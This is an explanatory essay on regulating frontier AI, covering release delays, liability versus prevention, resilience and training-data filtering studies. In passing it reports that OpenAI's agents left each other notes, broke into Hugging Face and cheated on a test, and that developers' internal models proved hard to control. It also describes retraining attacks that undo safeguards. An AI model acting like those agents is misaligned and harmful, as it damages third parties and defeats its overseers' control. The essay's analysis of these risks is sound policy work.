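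OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards achieve little once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. This is partly true, because a criminal who can use an unguarded model doesn't need to get past OpenAI's filters. However, two dangerous models can do more harm than one, particularly if the second is cheaper or better known. And if every developer has a clause like this, the least careful one can loosen the rules for all of them. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause. Outside auditors could make it safer by checking whether the rival's safeguards are as poor as OpenAI believes.

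### What a delay costs

The stock market adds pressure to release new capabilities. According to a Reuters story that Basu cites, Anthropic's share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning protects the company against later shareholder complaints, but it doesn't make delaying a release any less expensive.

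Anthropic told investors that by the end of July its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $5.4 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each month of delay would cost the company roughly $540 million in sales. If a regulator caught a quarter of the companies that skipped a required one-month delay, the penalty would have to exceed about $2.2 billion to deter a company facing that loss. The Illinois law's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. The European Union's maximum of 3% of turnover is closer to the amount needed, at just under $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue.

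A delay hurts a company more when it is behind its rivals. Yicai reported that OpenAI's revenue reached $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, and its growth disappointed some of its investors. The company paused training anyway. Altman has also said that OpenAI will delay its share sale until it can "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder. But private investors can also apply pressure, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time.

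### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

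OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

The report doesn't measure how common these doubts are, and people with strong worries are more likely to talk to a journalist. But employees can see models that outsiders can't, and two OpenAI employees had warned about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

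Anthropic is right about internal use, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A developer that withholds its best model from customers can still use it to speed up its own research. This would look like restraint from outside, but the company's lead over everyone else, including its overseers, would keep growing.

### The White House and Congress

President Trump's position has shifted repeatedly. In June 2026 his administration took two Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to stagger a release. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", Condon writes. Within days he presided over the White House Accord, and in October he set up an AI task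 force.

In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Trump's actions have been more consistent than his statements. His administration has intervened against particular models when officials saw a security threat, and has asked companies for voluntary promises about everything else. It has not supported a general limit on capabilities, so companies lack the assurance requested in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that the government will restrain their rivals. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

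Congress has not filled the gap. The bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Two weeks earlier, Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections, and probably also between the elections and the new Congress, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He was promoting his own narrow bill at the time, so he had a reason to describe the alternatives as hopeless.

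Voters seem more willing to slow AI development than their representatives are. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible. Support for the rules may have risen since the incidents of 2026. But respondents gave up nothing by favouring safety, and Gallup did not tell them how much slower development would be or mention what China might do. Politicians usually respond to the issues that decide people's votes, and broad support for AI rules does not show that AI is one of them.

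### Would slowing down alone help?

Critics of unilateral restraint argue that it lets less careful developers take the lead. If the most safety-minded company stops, its competitors take its customers, hire its frustrated researchers and set the industry's standards. The company also loses influence with governments, and its safety researchers can no longer study the most capable models. Critics make the same argument about the US stopping while China continues, since Chinese developers release the weights of strong models and nobody can recall them. The danger remains, they say, because someone else builds the model a few months later.

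This is a serious argument against a long halt by one company or one country, but a much weaker one against the kinds of restraint that have actually happened. The best openly available Chinese models were still some months behind the American frontier in late 2026, so a two-week pause could not have given up the lead. Trump says the US is "leading China by a lot". If so, it can give up some of that lead to make its models safer. The lead does little for safety if nobody is ever willing to do that.

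Holding back a release can also slow a developer's rivals. They learn from public models by copying features and by distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. A model kept internal can still be stolen, but rivals lose the easiest way to catch up.

The argument also depends on who counts as careful. Every leading developer can claim to be the responsible one that must stay in front, and they can't all be right. OpenAI missed at least three warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it was among the more open companies afterwards. Independent audits could test such claims by measuring developers' safeguards against the same standard. Without audits, any developer can excuse its work by saying that someone worse would do it.

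A rule that bound every American developer would address domestic competition, because none of them would lose customers to another by obeying it. International competition is harder to address. Trump and Xi's agreement to share information could help each side believe the other's account of the dangers, but it sets no limits. To hold back a capability together, the two governments would need to be able to check each other's largest training runs. This would require audits at the highest assurance levels, which Brundage and colleagues thought were still out of reach at the start of 2026, so for now either government can truthfully say that it cannot know whether the other has stopped.

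## Does prevention work better than correction afterwards?

The case for prevention is stronger for harms that would bankrupt the company responsible or that nobody can undo, such as a pandemic. For smaller harms that people notice quickly, such as a chatbot's wrong advice about a refund, correction is usually cheaper and keeps fewer useful products off the market. Many dangers from frontier AI fall in between, and some critics of prevention would rather spend the money on making society more resilient. Some experimental evidence also suggests that dangerous knowledge is easier to keep out of a model than to remove later.

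### When the threat of lawsuits is enough

In theory, lawsuits alone can make companies careful. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard economic model. A company spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h then happens with probability p(x), which falls as the company spends more. The best outcome for society is the lowest total of spending on care and expected harm:

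x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, a company must pay for all the harm it causes. It then bears the full cost of both its precautions and the harm, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. No official has to work out which precautions are worthwhile, and a court only has to measure the damage.

Most accident law uses a different rule, negligence, under which a company pays only if it took less care than it should have. This rule also produces the right level of care if courts set the standard correctly. But a careful company doesn't pay for the accidents that happen anyway, so it has a reason to do too much of whatever is risky. For example, a developer that tested every model properly might still release too many.

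Both results assume that the company can pay in full and that someone will make it pay. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four conditions that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules set in advance work better.

| Condition | Lawsuits work better if | Safety rules work better if | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows much more than officials | Officials know about as much | Developers know more, but they also misjudge their own models |
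| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm exceeds what the company owns | No developer could pay for a pandemic |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them | The harm is slow to appear or hard to trace | Tracing is hard if an attacker used a model in secret |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare and companies are many | Officials can check companies cheaply | There are few developers to check, but good tests are expensive |

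Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than regulation, because a court examines a company's precautions only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator also has to inspect companies that will never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) makes this argument in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. The advantage is small for frontier AI because there are only about ten developers. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, a basic audit of all ten would cost $3 million to $6 million.

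Shavell concluded in 1984 that lawsuits should be the main control on ordinary accidents, while activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment need direct limits. Frontier AI has features of both groups, since the same model can give one person bad tax advice and help another attack a power grid.

### A precaution that Norvale would not buy

Suppose Norvale is worth $5 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $100 billion of harm. A $200 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.1%.

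| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million |
| Expected damages paid by Norvale | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million |

Society would gain $900 million from a precaution that costs $200 million. Norvale would save only $45 million, because it can't lose more than the $5 billion it has. The threat of lawsuits therefore doesn't make the precaution worthwhile for Norvale, even though victims in this example always sue, always win and take everything it owns. Under negligence, Norvale would owe nothing once it had taken the precaution, so it would save the full $50 million, which is still far less than the $200 million cost.

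Norvale would pay for the precaution if it expected to bear at least 22% of the harm (200 / 900). If victims always won, it would need about $22 billion in assets to bear that share. The largest developers have more than that. Anthropic expected to raise about five times as much when it went public, so the threat of a $100 billion judgment should make it more careful than Norvale.

The problem returns when a disaster is too large for any company to pay for. The International Monetary Fund put the cost of COVID-19 to the world economy at more than $12 trillion. A developer would also be less able to compensate victims after a disaster, because its value depends mostly on the profits investors expect it to make, and many of those would disappear.

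Insurance doesn't solve this by itself. Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and may owe $100,000. If this person bought full insurance, 70% of the premium would go towards covering the $70,000 they couldn't have paid anyway. For Norvale the share would be 95%, so it has little reason to buy full cover.

A law could require Norvale to buy insurance. A fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and $100 million with it, so Norvale would choose to spend the $200 million on the precaution. But the insurer would need to have $100 billion available, and it would need something like an audit to know whether Norvale had taken the precaution.

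A regulator could order Norvale to take the precaution, but only if the regulator knows that the precaution exists and roughly how much it helps. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation gets the right result alone, because companies may escape paying for harm and regulators lack knowledge, and that using both is generally better. Independent audits strengthen regulation by giving officials some of the knowledge they lack.

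Courts can also make companies too cautious. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that when courts make mistakes, even a careful company can't predict whether it will lose a case, and it may give up a useful activity. They suggest setting safety standards based on some information about risk gathered beforehand. Meeting the standard would reduce a company's penalties or, in some situations, protect it from lawsuits entirely.

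The early version of California's SB 813 offered certified AI developers that kind of protection. If a lenient certifier approved Norvale, the company would lose even its $45 million incentive to be careful.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Correction is weakest where the harm is permanent. If polluted water kills someone, damages can't undo the loss as they could by paying for a new pump. A short delay beforehand can therefore be very valuable when the harm would be permanent.

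Suppose there is a 2% chance that Norvale's newest model is dangerous, and three more months of tests would settle the question. The delay would cost users $100 million in lost benefits. Waiting is worthwhile if a dangerous model would do more than $5 billion of harm that Norvale could not reverse after release, since 2% of $5 billion is $100 million. Norvale should therefore release the model now if it runs the model on its own servers and could stop nearly all the harm by switching it off, but should wait if it plans to post the weights, which it can never recall.

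Real tests rarely establish for certain whether a model is dangerous, so this calculation slightly overstates the benefit of delay. If three months of tests would catch only half of dangerous models, the irreversible harm would have to exceed $10 billion to justify the delay.

Correction also requires someone to notice the harm. OpenAI has a security team, but its agents left each other notes for two months before they broke into Hugging Face. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that the tool existed. If a terrorist made a pathogen with a chatbot's help, investigators might not be able to identify the chatbot, and the developer of an open model run on a laptop would have no records of its use.

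Even a rich company can lack a financial reason to prevent harm that is hard to trace. If only one disaster in five led to a successful claim, a company that could pay the full $100 billion would expect the $200 million precaution to save it only $180 million in damages.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A regulator that wants to prevent harm has to act before the harm is visible, and may then regulate the wrong thing. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls this the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its effects on society, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (Collingridge, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the effects are clear, the technology is often too embedded in the economy to control easily.

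Suppose a city lets Norvale's model run its water pumps. In the first month, the city could stop using the model in an afternoon. Five years later, the operators who knew the manual controls have retired and the new pumps accept commands only from software. If the city then finds a fault in the model, it may have to keep using the model while it looks for a replacement.

Something like this may already be happening. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than operators can protect against the risks.

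Collingridge wanted people to keep their decisions easy to reverse, so that they could correct mistakes when they found them. He didn't think better forecasting was the answer. The city could keep its manual controls and train new staff to use them. A developer could release a model in stages and keep the weights on its own servers. Neither has to predict what will go wrong with the model to take these precautions.

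Laws can become entrenched too. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to start with transparency laws and use the evidence they produce to write stricter rules later. The article accepts that laws are hard to undo, but calls this approach "dangerously naive" on Amodei's own timeline, which put powerful AI one or two years away. The evidence could arrive after the danger if that timeline is right. But if it is badly wrong, legislators who hurry could leave the country with rules for a technology that never appeared. An expiry date would reduce the harm from an early mistake by forcing legislators to review the rule.

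### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a well-known case against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people find out what is dangerous largely by trying things, so a rule that forbids any trial without proof of safety also prevents them from learning. He added that new products often replace more dangerous old ones, so blocking them preserves the old dangers.

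Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing predicted dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers nobody predicted. Anticipation suits dangers that people understand well. When people understand the dangers poorly, they may spend heavily on many threats that never materialise and have little left to deal with one that does.

Developers learned much of what they know about safeguards through trial and error. Users found jailbreaks that no internal team had thought of, and developers trained later models to resist them. The Hugging Face break-in also fits Wildavsky's argument fairly well, since the known damage was limited and OpenAI greatly strengthened its monitoring afterwards.

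But people can learn from an error only if they survive it and pay attention to it. OpenAI missed at least three chances to learn from its agents' behaviour before the break-in. Trial and error is a good way to improve a refund chatbot, but it is a poor way to learn whether a model can build a weapon, and nobody can use it to find out which safeguards work against engineered pandemics.

### What prevention costs

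A ban is a much more expensive form of prevention than a precaution. Suppose that Norvale's model, which has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm, would also bring its users $3 billion in benefits. Releasing it would be worth $2 billion to society on average without the precaution and $2.7 billion with it, after subtracting the precaution's $200 million cost and the remaining $100 million of expected harm. Banning the model would be worth nothing. Society should prefer a ban to a release without the precaution only if the risk is above 3%.

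Shavell's argument therefore supports making Norvale take the precaution, but not banning every model that might be dangerous. The argument is hard to apply because nobody knows whether the true risk is 1% or 5%, and a frightened regulator can easily pick the higher number.

Regulators also have a bias towards blocking, because they are blamed if a model they approved causes a disaster, while patients never find out that a blocked model would have helped doctors catch their cancers earlier. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Every month that these cars are kept off the road, some people die in crashes the cars would have avoided.

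The US government has restricted a technology too much before. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes how officials put export controls on encryption software, proposed that the government should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, so the restrictions would have made people less safe if they had lasted.

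The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline is a more recent example of a poorly targeted preventive measure, though it was reversed quickly.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours preparing to slow the automation of AI research, but concedes that the downsides might outweigh the benefits, especially if government implements the rules badly. Its proposals therefore target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. This restriction is sensible, but someone still has to decide which development qualifies.

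### Making society harder to hurt

Narayanan and Kapoor favor investing in resilience over trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of people's hands, a position they first proposed in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). Resilience involves both prevention and correction. For example, a hospital backs up its records before an attack so that it can recover afterwards. Unlike restricting capabilities, this changes the hospital rather than the AI model.

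Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies built safer browsers and operating systems, installed fixes faster and paid people to report flaws. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed humans for years, and anyone has been able to download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. They admit that the change was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline.

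The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those older programs found flaws but left the rest of an attack to a skilled person, whereas OpenAI's agents carried out a break-in by themselves. Defenders also have to install the repairs, and many of the about 50,000 community water systems in the US are too small to employ a security specialist.

To prevent biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the steps after someone has the information. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make custom DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures work whichever model the attacker used, including a stolen or foreign one, and even if the attacker used no AI.

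Limits on models, by contrast, depend on a single barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck. They understate the importance of chips, but more efficient training does make chips a weaker bottleneck than uranium. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if limits were the only defence, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could make that defence fail.

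Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They have an interest in this argument, since they make it while announcing a nonprofit to work on such questions. But the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor gave in May for the neglect is convincing. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, while protecting schools, hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and years of cooperation between agencies, all of which the US federal government is bad at providing.

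Gandhi (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposes sets of indicators for assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience to the risks of advanced AI, which could help a government tell whether it is making progress. Such an assessment would complement tests of models, because the same model could do much more damage in a country with poor hospitals and old computers. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research institute RAND, argues that if AI accidents and attacks become a permanent problem, a country's gain from AI will depend on how much is left after it has paid for the damage.

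The two camps disagree less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor think testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They also list auditing among the measures that people on both sides support. Even a resilient society can't recover from every shock. A fast-spreading engineered virus could kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine, however well a country had prepared its hospitals.

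### How much time a limit buys

Most limits on a capability eventually lose their effect because other developers catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects today's frontier risks to reach such models eventually unless someone intervenes.

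Using AI is also getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a hard science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At the average 13-fold rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

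Compute thresholds and chip controls restrict training, but this estimate measures the cost of running a model to reach a particular score. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and none measures whether a model can help with an attack. Roodman and Bye also find that the cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only about fivefold a year two years later.

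If Norvale runs its model behind filters, a lower price gives more people access but leaves the filters in place. But once a model with the same ability and no safeguards exists, a lower price lets an attacker run thousands of copies instead of a few.

A limit that only delays an AI capability can still be worth having if someone uses the time to prepare. Suppose a new hacking ability does $2 billion of damage a month until defenders have repaired their systems, which takes six months. If attackers and defenders get the ability at the same time, the damage totals $12 billion. If defenders get it four months earlier, attackers have only two months before the repairs are finished, and the damage falls to $4 billion. If nobody repairs anything during those four months, the delay only postpones the $12 billion of damage.

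Limits and resilience can therefore depend on each other, as they did in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers can act early, by removing dangerous material from the text a model learns from, or late, by training the model on everything and then trying to suppress what it shouldn't know. Both happen before release, so both count as prevention. Comparing them shows how much timing matters, but not whether rules work better than lawsuits.

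In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without dangerous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments.

The filter first searched every document for terms that an AI model had picked out of about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents had fewer than two of these terms and needed no further check. The stricter version of the filter removed all the rest. In the two-stage version, a small classifier, an AI program, judged whether the content of the flagged documents really was a concern. This version used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

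O'Brien and colleagues used harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology to test the models' knowledge. Many of the questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a test with four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the models couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

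The main comparison was between filtering and circuit breaking, one of the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training. Circuit breaking trains a finished model further so that its processing breaks down when a forbidden subject comes up. The two methods worked about equally well as long as nobody tampered with the models.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing biology knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about it. The models were substantially resistant to this for up to 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and some within a few dozen. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to quickly undo circuit breaking, one of these safeguards, but the filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge after such training.

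The likely reason is that later training mostly covers knowledge up, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model from the beginning.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues caution that their filters removed a lot of text, which may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

### How far the result goes

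Ten thousand steps is a big improvement, but it is still not a big obstacle, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, which costs roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. Finding good text to train on would be harder. The harmless dataset and test questions that the researchers used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material would probably be more difficult to assemble, which might stop an amateur but not a government.

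A filtered model can also use information it is given. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, and an AI agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But every defence failed when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the passage.

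This weakness could be useful when a model stays on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. A vetted biologist would then get full answers, while an unvetted user who got past the filters would get little dangerous information.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to go along with a harmful request can arise without any particular document. If so, filtering would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from cheating on their test. Filtering is also hard to apply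 to hacking, because good programmers need much of the knowledge that attackers use.

Efforts to make finished models forget, known as "unlearning", have been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues describe existing methods as easy to attack, hard to evaluate and likely to damage other abilities. They also tried teaching their models false biology in the last phase of training, but this often raised the models' scores on the real questions.

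A later experiment addressed the problem that filters miss some documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Shilov and colleagues trained a small model so that whatever it learned about biology went into a separate set of weights, which they then deleted. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. This method falls between filtering and unlearning, because the researchers removed the knowledge at the end but had to plan the removal from the start.

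These results may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger and might work out missing facts from the rest of science. Still, the results suggest that the best time to limit a model's dangerous knowledge is before training, when the developer chooses the data. Laws that apply at release come too late for that. An auditor at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level, who can inspect samples of the training data, could at least check whether a developer used the filter it claimed to use.

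### Which harms suit which approach

| Harm | Can the company pay for it? | Can anyone undo it? | Would people notice in time? | Approach with the stronger case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice or faulty code | Usually | Mostly | Usually | Correction |
| Biased hiring | Usually | Partly | Rarely | Audits during use, then lawsuits |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Usually | Partly | Slowly | Monitoring during use, then correction |
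| Cyberattacks on hospitals or utilities | Sometimes | Partly | Usually | Resilience, with a head start for defenders |
| An engineered pandemic | No | No | No | Prevention, backed by resilience |
| Lasting loss of control over a powerful model | No | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Prevention |

Correction afterwards suits everyday harms because they are varied. No regulator could list in advance every way a chatbot might mislead a customer, but a court can deal with each case as it comes. A licence for every chatbot would cost more than most of the mistakes it prevented, and small companies would find it hardest to get one.

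Bias and emotional dependence are hard to address through either prevention or later correction. They develop slowly and differ from person to person, so tests before release may miss them, and victims may not connect the harm with the product. Regular checks on how people use the system after release would let correction begin sooner.

The case for prevention is probably stronger for engineered pandemics than for any other AI risk. They meet nearly all of Shavell's conditions for setting rules in advance, and people understand the danger well enough to justify anticipation in Wildavsky's sense. Officials know which pathogens they fear, developers can test models on related tasks, and filtering is a precaution that takes fairly few resources.

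Loss of control is a harder case because, although the harm could be just as permanent, nobody has seen a large example and experts disagree about how likely one is. A regulator that acted now would be in the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma and might require the wrong safeguards. This uncertainty favours precautions that would help under many theories of the danger, such as monitoring a company's own agents, keeping the ability to shut them down, and letting outsiders check that both work.
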